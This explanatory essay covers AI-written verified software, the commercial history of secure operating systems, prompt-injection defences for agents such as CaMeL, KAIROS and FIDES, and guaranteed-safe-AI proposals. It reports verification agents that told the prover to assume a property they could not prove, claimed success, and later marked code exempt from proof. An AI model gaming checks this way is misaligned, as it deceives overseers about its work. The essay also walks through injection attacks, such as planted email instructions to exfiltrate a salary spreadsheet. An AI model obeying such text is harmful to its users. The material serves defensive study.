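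AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. When limited to five attempts per theorem, it proved 37%. For each theorem, the researchers gave it the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with these and 24 without them. Its successful proofs were short, with 670 steps in all, or about two each. It proved 13 of the 46 theorems that connect the C code to the executable specification.

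He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system that searches for a proof one step at a time:

1. A small trained model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If one fails because it names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names.
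3. Other tools discard duplicates and search for counterexamples, which show that a line of attack can't succeed.
4. The system continues from the positions that the model's probabilities rate most highly.

If the search runs out of time, the system passes its 16 best positions to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps, and filtering removed almost three quarters of the results.

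This system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test, which used FVEL, a collection that covers seL4's proofs. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%, so older tools could already have achieved a good part of this result. The system did much better on theorems with short proofs, and proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. All the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test.

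He and colleagues also report that their system reduces experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8%, but this figure mostly reflects the system's success rate. They gave the system the opening lines of the human proof and measured how much it could then complete. They counted every theorem equally, regardless of length, and treated the 77.6% that the system proved without any opening lines as a complete saving. The share of proof lines is probably a better measure of the work saved.

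The two scores are not directly comparable because the systems were tested on different theorems and under different conditions. AutoReal received the relevant lemmas, while the other system had to find them. AutoReal also had 256 attempts at each proof, whereas the other system could search for up to two hours with Isabelle's help. Results for Selene, an earlier method that prompts a general-purpose model for proofs, show how much the test matters. Selene scored 27% on 340 seL4 theorems selected by its developers, but 5.6% in He and colleagues' comparison, which used a different version of GPT-4. *PROMISE* (2026) uses yet another set, of 223 theorems.

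Both tests also start after people have done much of the hardest work. The theorems are known to be true, and people have already chosen the definitions, found the invariants and arranged the argument into lemmas. On a new kernel, many of the first statements would be false because the code or the specification was wrong. When a system fails to prove a statement, it must help its users tell whether the statement is false or the system missed a proof. Neither test measured how well AI repairs proofs after a code change, although that might be its most immediate use for seL4.

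Memorisation is a smaller worry. seL4's proofs are public, so the original models may have seen them before further training. However, about 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the human ones. According to He and colleagues, similarity to the human proofs fell as proofs got longer, the opposite of what they would expect from a model reciting them.

### Software that agents write and prove

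The seL4 tests used small models because they are cheap to run. Much stronger models now work as agents, which can read a whole project, run the proof checker and revise their work when a proof fails. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an early agent of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager". *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, dates the larger change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appeared. Agents have since written a verified replacement for the OCaml language's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, in over 100,000 lines of code and proof.

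The F* team's most informative example on cost is an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Project Everest, an earlier research effort, had verified many parts of TLS but never finished the proof of the main handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys. According to the F* team's *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, agents using GPT-5.5 produced a first verified version in about two weeks, for around $3,000 in model fees. The implementation has more than 130,000 lines of code and proof, which F* turns into about 45,000 lines of C.

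That is about 7 cents per line of C, compared with hundreds of dollars for seL4, but the two prices cover different things. The $3,000 doesn't include the team's salaries. The agents reused encryption code that people had already verified, and a separate tool generated 15,000 lines of the C. The program supports only one common way of using TLS, and its proof shows that the code follows a specification but doesn't show that the protocol keeps data secret. The team doesn't consider it ready for production. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be only about $7 per line.

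*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a better idea of how much human time agents save. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised agents that wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is a factor of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 in his cautious estimate to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agents' instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case.

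Most of this collection has weaker guarantees than seL4. For the newer encryption schemes and all the communication protocols, the proofs show only that the code won't make errors such as reading outside its memory. The agents proved that some simpler components, including the widely used AES cipher, compute the right result.

Agents have proved deeper properties elsewhere, as in con-leche, the verified proof checker for Lean.

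### Who checks the specification?

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that most developers avoid it because bugs cost them less than the proofs that would remove them. If AI makes proofs cheap, that calculation changes. AI also increases the need for proofs, because people can't carefully review all the code it writes. He thought it wouldn't matter if a model wrote an invalid proof, since the proof checker would reject it and make the model try again.

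The results from 2026 support him on price, but he put too much trust in the checker. Lean's checker accepted a false proof in July, and Philipp's agents got around the process without needing a bug. When one agent couldn't prove a property of its code, it told the prover to assume the property and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some code legitimately needs exemptions, so Philipp couldn't ban them all, and a person had to review each case.

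Kleppmann expected the main difficulty to move to the specification, which someone must still write and which may not describe what its users want. He thought this would be manageable because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof. seL4's specification is at least much shorter than its proof. He and colleagues give about 3,000 lines for its simplest abstract specification and more than 100,000 for the proof. But a short specification can still be wrong or incomplete.

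Testing caught two of Philipp's bugs. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, an agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the formula. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the standard implementation, it appeared to connect properly, but the first encrypted message failed. In FrodoKEM, an agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the error.

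The F* team faced the same problem on a larger scale, since its TLS specification runs to a few thousand lines and agents wrote it. The team tested the program in both directions against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS. It also had agents prove that, under the specification, two sides that agree on the messages they exchanged end up with the same keys, as any correct specification should guarantee. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents can produce good specifications after several rounds of criticism and revision, but it still calls matching specifications to people's intentions "perhaps the most important open problem" in the field.

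TLS and SSH are favourable cases because each has a published standard and established programs to test against. A company that wants verified software for its own payroll rules may have neither. It could ask an agent to work out a specification from its existing program. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes agents doing this while translating unverified code. But if the old program miscalculates overtime, the specification may require the new one to make the same mistake. Someone who knows the rules would have to read the specification closely enough to catch the error, and cheaper proofs don't reduce the time that takes.

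## Did buyers want security enough to pay for it?

Cheaper proofs matter only if someone will buy the verified systems. When Ann Hardy tried to sell KeyKOS in the 1980s, few customers thought they needed a secure system. In 2012 she told the Charles Babbage Institute that this was because hardly anyone was on a network yet. In 2016 she told the Computer History Museum that customers first saw no need for security because they expected each department to have its own minicomputer, which only colleagues would use, and later because they had personal computers that nobody else used. They worried about theft by their own staff but had not considered that outsiders might want their data.

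One banker didn't want to buy a secure system, saying it was cheaper to charge customers a little more and cover the losses. Suppose a bank loses $5 million a year to fraud because its computers are insecure, and a secure system would prevent $4 million of that but cost $6 million a year to run. The bank would be $2 million a year worse off with the secure system. If it could also recover its fraud losses through higher fees, it would have little reason to look for a cheaper secure system.

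These are one founder's memories, recorded two decades or more after Key Logic closed. She could date the banker's remark only to the 1980s "or maybe later". In 2012 she spoke of a brief period of big sales, and in 2016 she said the company hadn't had very many customers. Both may be true, since the licence to Sperry alone would have been a big sale for a start-up. As a founder, she also has some reason to blame the market instead of the product.

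Her explanation about networks is only partly convincing. Businesses went online in the 1990s but did not rush to buy secure operating systems, and in 2016 she still thought that many people "aren't quite awake yet". The banker's reasoning explains this better because it doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant of the risk.

### Digital's cancelled security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation made the VAX, one of the most successful minicomputers of the time. In 1981 its engineers began planning a VAX security kernel that would earn the US government's highest security rating. The kernel was a hypervisor, so a customer could run isolated copies of Digital's usual operating system for secret and unclassified work. It was not a capability system, and the planned proofs covered its design but not its code.

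Digital had a working prototype by 1984 but didn't begin full tests at customers' sites until late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could get the rating. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, before selling any copies.

By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. US export rules made it hard to sell such a secure system abroad, even to NATO allies. Digital had plans to deal with the technical problems, but didn't expect to earn back the cost.

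Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, attributes the cancellation of Digital's VAX/SVS kernel to an insufficient market. He managed the group and made the decision, so he knew the business case well but was also defending his own choice. Some people on the project thought there were enough potential users. Two decades later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) were still drawing lessons about access control and verification from the kernel's technical work, in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

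Digital avoided two of the problems that held back other secure systems. It was an established company, so buyers had no reason to fear it would go out of business, as a start-up might, and its kernel could run their existing software. It was also counting on a customer that had been asking for secure computers for 20 years.

### What the ratings demanded

The US government was one buyer that needed secure computers. By 1970 the Air Force wanted people without security clearance to use the same mainframes that processed data for its classified missions. An expert panel had just concluded that no existing system could do this safely. In 1972 another panel estimated that the lack of a secure system was costing $100 million a year.

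At first the government paid for research and planned to order secure systems built to its own specifications. The Air Force's main project ended in 1976 when its funding ran out. By the end of the decade the Defense Department planned instead to publish security criteria, let manufacturers develop commercial products, and evaluate those products against the criteria. It published the criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book. Each class in the table below also includes the requirements of the classes listed above it. The counts come from Lipner.

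| Class | Main additional requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records users' actions and clears storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | Developers write a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Developers argue convincingly that the design fits the model | 5 |
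| A1 | Developers specify the design formally and prove that it fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required less than the seL4 team later achieved, because its proof didn't have to cover the code. Early drafts included a class A2 that would have required the proof to cover the code, but the final version mentioned it only as a future possibility.

Officials expected manufacturers to start at C2 and then move to higher ratings. Instead, 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below. The 76 include repeat evaluations of the same products.

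One reason was that the higher classes were designed to keep military secrets from people with lower clearances, and few buyers needed that. Banks don't give their customers clearances, and they worry more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it. According to Lipner, it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers would not use the label-based controls. Even the military found them awkward. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a message system and found it almost unusable. The controls bar a program from writing to less secret places, so a program that has read a secret message can't then send an unclassified reply.

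Evaluations also took so long that products were out of date by the end. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in evaluation. Agencies would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and buy something newer and cheaper. The resulting low sales raised the price of each copy, which put off more buyers. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system rated A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The company settled for B3 and did no more formal work.

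### The price of the highest rating

The best cost record comes from LOCK, a system funded by the US government and intended to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. The government contract required the developers to log their hours. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) reports that they spent 64,448 hours on ordinary development of the trusted software and 37,581 on formal specifications and proofs. The formal work therefore added 58% to the cost of that software. Together with extra checks on the encryption software, it added 26% to the cost of all the project's software development.

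That is a modest premium, and users would hardly have noticed a loss of speed, since LOCK could run Unix software about 97% as fast as the hardware maker's own version of Unix. But it had no windows or graphics, and its developers added internet networking only in 1992, five years after they began. By then the contract work had cost about $23 million. The developers spent another $9 million turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which controls email between military networks with different levels of secrecy. It sold to military and government sites, and its security design became the basis for a commercial firewall.

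The formal work was good at finding the flaws it targeted, uncovering 68% of the security flaws in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. But only 14% of all the flaws developers found while working on the mail guard were of a type that formal methods could detect. Buyers also care about crashes and missing features, so they would not have noticed most of what they paid for.

### A rule that changed what vendors sold

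In 1987 the government began requiring agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2 or better. Officials promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed at most six evaluations a year before 1994, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated, so government buyers could hardly avoid a C2 system.

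The rule succeeded because it required only modest additions to products that manufacturers already sold. Still, Lipner doubts it was worth the effort and thinks manufacturers might have added the features anyway. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for C2, so some companies hired contractors to write documents that their programmers never used. By the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial products had shown that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the people running the US evaluation scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

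Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. The C2 rule suggests a narrower conclusion, that the government could get manufacturers to make small changes to mainstream products but could not make a separate line of highly secure ones profitable.

### Worse is better

Richard Gabriel, a Lisp programmer and company founder, offered an explanation that has little to do with security. In *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big* (1991), he asked why Unix and the C language had spread faster than systems he considered better designed. He contrasted a style he associated with MIT, in which designers insist on correct behaviour and a clean interface even if this makes the system harder to build, with the Unix style, which keeps the system simple to build even if users must handle some awkward cases themselves.

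Suppose a program asks the operating system to read some data, and something interrupts the request halfway. An MIT designer would have the operating system restart the request automatically, which takes complicated code but spares the programmer from dealing with the interruption. Early Unix simply returned an error, and every programmer had to write code to check for it and retry.

Gabriel's "worse is better" argument is that the simpler system spreads first because it runs on cheap machines and is easy to move to new ones. Its users come to accept its faults and gradually fix the worst of them. By the time the better design is ready, most people already have something nearly as good.

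KeyKOS partly fits this account. Ann Hardy told the Computer History Museum that KeyKOS needed hardware for paging and for protecting the kernel's memory, which early minicomputers lacked. Unix had begun on small machines, while KeyKOS had to wait for better hardware. But KeyKOS wasn't especially large, and its later version needed very little memory.

seL4 is harder to reconcile with Gabriel's argument. Its designers kept the kernel simple and left most of the operating system to its users, which sounds like the Unix style taken to an extreme. It still spread slowly, at a time when Linux already gave programmers a complete system for free.

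### The advantage of an installed base

An established system also benefits from already having many users. Programmers write software for the systems with the most users, and that software attracts more users. This can keep a secure system from spreading even if every buyer wants one.

Suppose 1,000 companies would each avoid $50,000 a year in losses by switching to a more secure system. The first company to switch has to spend $200,000 a year replacing software that the new system can't run. Once most of the others have switched, software makers support the new system and this cost falls to $20,000 a year. Each company would gain $30,000 a year if they all switched together, but any company that switched alone would lose $150,000 a year. Poor sales therefore don't prove that buyers place no value on security.

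This explanation works better for EROS, which had few applications, than for LOCK or Digital's kernel. Both could run existing software, so their buyers didn't have to wait for others to switch. Weak demand and missing features better explain what happened to them.

If the installed base is a large part of the problem, secure designs should do better where one company chooses all the software in a product. To some extent they have. Apple controls what runs on the iPhone's security processor, so customers don't lose any applications there. It also benefits directly if thieves can't get data out of stolen phones, whereas Ann Hardy's banker could pass the losses on. NIO could put seL4 in its cars without asking drivers to replace any programs, and DARPA was able to have its researchers rebuild the software of a drone and a helicopter around seL4.

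But control over the product isn't enough to get a secure design adopted. Other car makers have as much control as NIO, yet far more cars use QNX than seL4. Apple chose a kernel from the L4 family but didn't insist on a proof. IBM controlled both the hardware and the operating system of the System/38, but removed the access rights from its pointers in the successor. DARPA was funding research rather than buying a fleet of aircraft. There is no sign that people bought NIO's cars because of the kernel.

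### What has changed by 2026?

Public funding has solved a free-rider problem. A proof about an open-source kernel benefits everyone who uses it, so each company would rather let another pay. DARPA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have funded work on seL4's proofs, and the British government paid for much of the work on CHERI. As a result, verified kernels and capability prototypes are available for more processors, but there is little evidence that this has created demand outside government. Public agencies also paid for LOCK and then became the main users of the product based on it.

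New laws put pressure on sellers instead. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways attackers can reach them, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Breaking the main rules can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, companies had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026, but most of the other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

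The Act doesn't require capabilities or proofs. The maker of a Linux-based security camera can comply by removing default passwords, closing unnecessary network connections and issuing updates promptly. A verified kernel might spare the company some urgent updates over those five years, which would give such kernels a commercial value they lacked in the 1980s. But the Act seems more likely to have the same effect as the C2 rule, under which established products improved a little and kept their place in the market.

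Liability could change the banker's calculation more directly, because it moves losses from customers to sellers. A revised EU directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property or destroyed personal data caused by defective software, without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a business's own losses, so a company that loses money because its payroll system fails would still depend on its contract with the supplier.

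Car regulation offers clearer evidence that rules can affect what people buy. Since July 2024, new cars sold in the EU have had to meet United Nations cybersecurity rules, and Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan there rather than redesign its electronics. But cars that run Linux and QNX also meet these rules, so the rules give car makers no particular reason to choose seL4. The C2 policy and the car rules both changed what was on sale, but neither has led buyers to adopt a capability system or a verified kernel.

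AI tools change the banker's calculation by making it cheaper for attackers to find flaws, which raises the cost of staying insecure, and by making proofs cheaper to write. But they also help the developers of Linux and Windows find and fix flaws sooner. When Anthropic reported faults in unverified parts of seL4, users needed to upgrade rather than switch to a new operating system.

The choice between faster patching and a more secure kernel probably depends on how easily a device can receive fixes. A phone can install one within days, so its maker may prefer faster patching. The owner of an industrial pump may not be able to stop it for an update for months, and the pump may outlast the company that wrote its software. For such a device, it makes more sense to pay in advance for a kernel with fewer flaws, but there is no good evidence yet that buyers have started to do so because of AI.

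## Can capabilities limit the harm a misled AI agent does?

Faster patching does little against prompt injection, because the weakness lies in how language models process text. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as email and file storage, to carry out tasks. It receives the user's request and everything it reads along the way as one stream of text. No known method makes a model reliably follow instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as data. In June 2026, a researcher at the security organisation OWASP still called this an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had become public in April 2026. SC Media pointed out that Microsoft's patch closed one route for stealing data but didn't fix the underlying problem, which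 Hardy had described in 1988.

### An assistant that summarises email

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise today's email. In one message, a stranger tells the assistant to forward her salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The assistant runs with Alice's permissions, so it can open her files and send messages. If the assistant follows the stranger's instruction, the file server checks whether Alice may open the spreadsheet, and the mail server checks whether she may send email. Both checks pass, so the spreadsheet is sent. The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for it.

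Now suppose the assistant starts with no permissions, and Alice's software gives it two capabilities, one to read today's messages and one to display a summary. The stranger's text may mislead the model just as badly, but the assistant has no capability for the spreadsheet or for sending email, so the most the stranger can do is spoil the summary.

AgentDojo, the standard test of such defences, includes a simple version of this idea: a filter that picks the tools for each task before the agent reads any untrusted text. The test has 97 tasks in simulated office work, banking, Slack and travel booking, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that on the banking tasks the filter stopped all 576 attacks but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 87% to 25%.

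For many useful tasks, the assistant's access can't be narrowed as easily as it can for Alice's summary. Suppose she asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The assistant has to read notes that other people can edit, open one of her files and send an email. Nobody can tell which file or address it needs without first reading the notes.

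Capabilities alone worked for Hardy's compiler because ordinary code determined which capability it used for the statistics and which for the debugging output. A language model that has just read an attacker's text may not choose the right capability as reliably.

### How CaMeL works

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who edits the notes can't add steps to the first model's plan, but can get the second model to return a false address.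 Their system, CaMeL, adds a check on where each value came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both describe how it works. For Alice's request, the steps are:

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. The planning model never reads the notes.
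2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the second model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores each answer as a variable and tags it as derived from the notes.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the values it would receive and their tags. The email policy might require a recipient whom Alice has marked as trusted. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Alice to approve it.

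If someone has added "delete Alice's calendar" to the notes, nothing happens, because the program has no line that deletes anything. If the notes contain a false address for Bob, the program will try to send the email there, but the policy blocks it. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the program runs. For example, if the planning model wrote "if the meeting was cancelled, tell Bob", the notes determine whether Bob gets that message.

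### Tags and keys

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are the tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, quotes the original definition: "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships". A CaMeL tag records a value's history but, unlike a KeyKOS key, doesn't give its holder access to anything. The interpreter, which can call all the tools, uses that history to decide whether to make a call. In this respect CaMeL is closer to the secrecy labels of the Orange Book than to KeyKOS.

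*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design closer to the older meaning. When an agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway keeps the full text and gives the agent a short summary and an unforgeable reference number. The agent can quote the number to ask for the invoice to be sent, but can't use it to retrieve the text. A separate program, the only one that can send email, looks up the invoice only after checking that a policy has approved that exact request, including the recipient. Unlike a KeyKOS key, the number expires after a set time and works only for one caller in one session, so no one else can use it.

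SecureClaw cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 31% to 0.6% with GPT-4o mini, a small model. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 61%.

### What the protection costs

Hempel and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4.1, using 629 attacks. KAIROS is their own system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
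|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| A separate model that detects planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by rules a model derives from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL let through a single attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. The test put CaMeL at one disadvantage, because nobody was there to approve the actions it blocked. If Alice had been present, she could have confirmed Bob's address and the task would have gone ahead. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of tasks.

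The loss also depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ran without any policies, so these losses come from CaMeL's split between models, not from blocked actions. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before any data had been read. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in a sensor's records can decide to look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already provides for it. Better models probably anticipate more of these cases, but some tasks can't be planned in advance at all.

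CaMeL also uses more tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 1.9 times as many tokens for a version of CaMeL that plans once, and almost 30 times as many for a related design that calls the planning model again at every step.

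### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. In their example, each agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent gets information from a database agent and passes a summary to a third agent, which sends messages. The data's tags are lost when the summary is passed on, and the third agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its planning model reads text that came from the database.

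The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on the output of any tool. The other carries data with its tags attached, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read that data. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded with no defence, 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent, and none out of 949 with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

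### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has gone furthest in turning this research into products. In May 2026 it added a system called FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). It has also built the same kind of check into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Both are experimental, and users have to switch them on.

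FIDES can keep one label for everything the agent has read so far, instead of tracking each value separately. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Each message's label lists who may read it, so Priya's is labeled {Alex, Priya} and Marco's {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes may go only to people on both lists, which means only to Alex. The agent therefore can't answer Marco without approval. The example has no attacker, so it shows that the labels also protect against a careless agent.

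The rule would also block harmless replies. If Marco had asked about lunch, the agent's answer would carry the same label, because the agent had already read Priya's message. The Naval Research Laboratory's message system had the same problem decades earlier. FIDES can reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text in variables that the main model doesn't read, much as CaMeL does, but this requires calls to a second model.

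KAIROS, which has the best balance in the table, postpones difficult decisions. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. Suppose a coding agent follows a web guide and adds a script that will run whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Such scripts are common, and this one might be harmless. KAIROS keeps the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send a private key to a stranger, a fixed policy blocks the request, and a second model uses that evidence to reject the script.

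This recovers most of the lost usefulness, but it relies on the second model's judgement. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse everything its fixed policy couldn't approve, it completed only 42.7% of tasks, close to CaMeL's figure. In a test with a weaker agent and an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded with KAIROS and 52.4% with no defence.

### Training the model to resist

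Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. This needs no policies and leaves the agent free to change its plan. The newest models are much better at ignoring such instructions than earlier ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded attack success rates of 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5 when the models had no other defence. They warn against reading too much into the zero, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

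Even a low success rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If each message has an independent 1.5% chance of misleading an agent, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Resistance learned in training may also weaken on unfamiliar tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks, and found that they succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% on more open-ended tasks.

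CaMeL can't easily be compared on those tasks because it fixes its program before the task begins, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. Training and systems like KAIROS are currently more practical defences for open-ended work. CaMeL makes more sense for routine tasks such as paying invoices, where the steps are known and one successful attack could have serious consequences. The two approaches also work together, since a model that resists planted instructions will less often return a false address for the policy to catch.

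### Policies, approvals and permitted harm

People have to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. In FIDES, if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, the system treats the pages as trusted by default. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every tool.

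When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, these systems usually ask the user. Someone who approves 50 harmless emails in a day may approve the 51st without reading it. Willison points out that even careful people do this, and Microsoft writes that constant approvals make people less vigilant. Agents can reduce the number of requests by taking the policies into account when they plan. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES needed people to step in 1.7 times less often than a simpler system with labels, and a policy-aware planner did better still.

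No policy prevents harm done through the actions it allows. The stranger's message in Alice's inbox could still make the summary leave out an urgent bill or report a meeting that isn't happening, and Alice might act on it. CaMeL doesn't check whether a summary is true, and Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done by the agent's text alone. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action their policies allow is what the user wanted.

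The interpreter and the policies also form a new trusted computing base, and CaMeL's has no proof like seL4's. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that its interpreter misses some ways one value can depend on another. Still, an interpreter for a small language is much easier to verify than a language model with billions of parameters.

All of this assumes that the attacker is outside and the planning model is trying to do what Alice asked. If the planning model pursued another goal, CaMeL would run its program as though it were Alice's request, and an address the model had made up would count as trusted. A policy on who may read the salary spreadsheet could still keep it from an outsider, but a policy that checked only where the address came from would not.

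Limits enforced outside the model are more reliable because they don't depend on why it misbehaves. An assistant with no capability for the spreadsheet can't send it, whether a stranger misled the model or sending it was the model's own goal. KAIROS guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine without permission, even if the agent is entirely hostile. However, its method of deciding what to permit assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from. An agent that manages a company's payments needs permission to make them, and if it has the wrong goal, it can do a great deal of damage with that permission alone.

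## Can an AI model itself be made safe by construction?

Permissions can keep a payment agent out of other people's files but can't ensure that it pays the right invoices. Some researchers want a guarantee that also covers what an AI system's actions do to the world. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

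They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI and its partners examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know the trigger. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins. For AI in the physical world, that kind of assurance is more realistic to hope for than a proof like seL4's.

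### World model, specification and verifier

In this proposal, a guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the designers don't know. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that outsiders can check.

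Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
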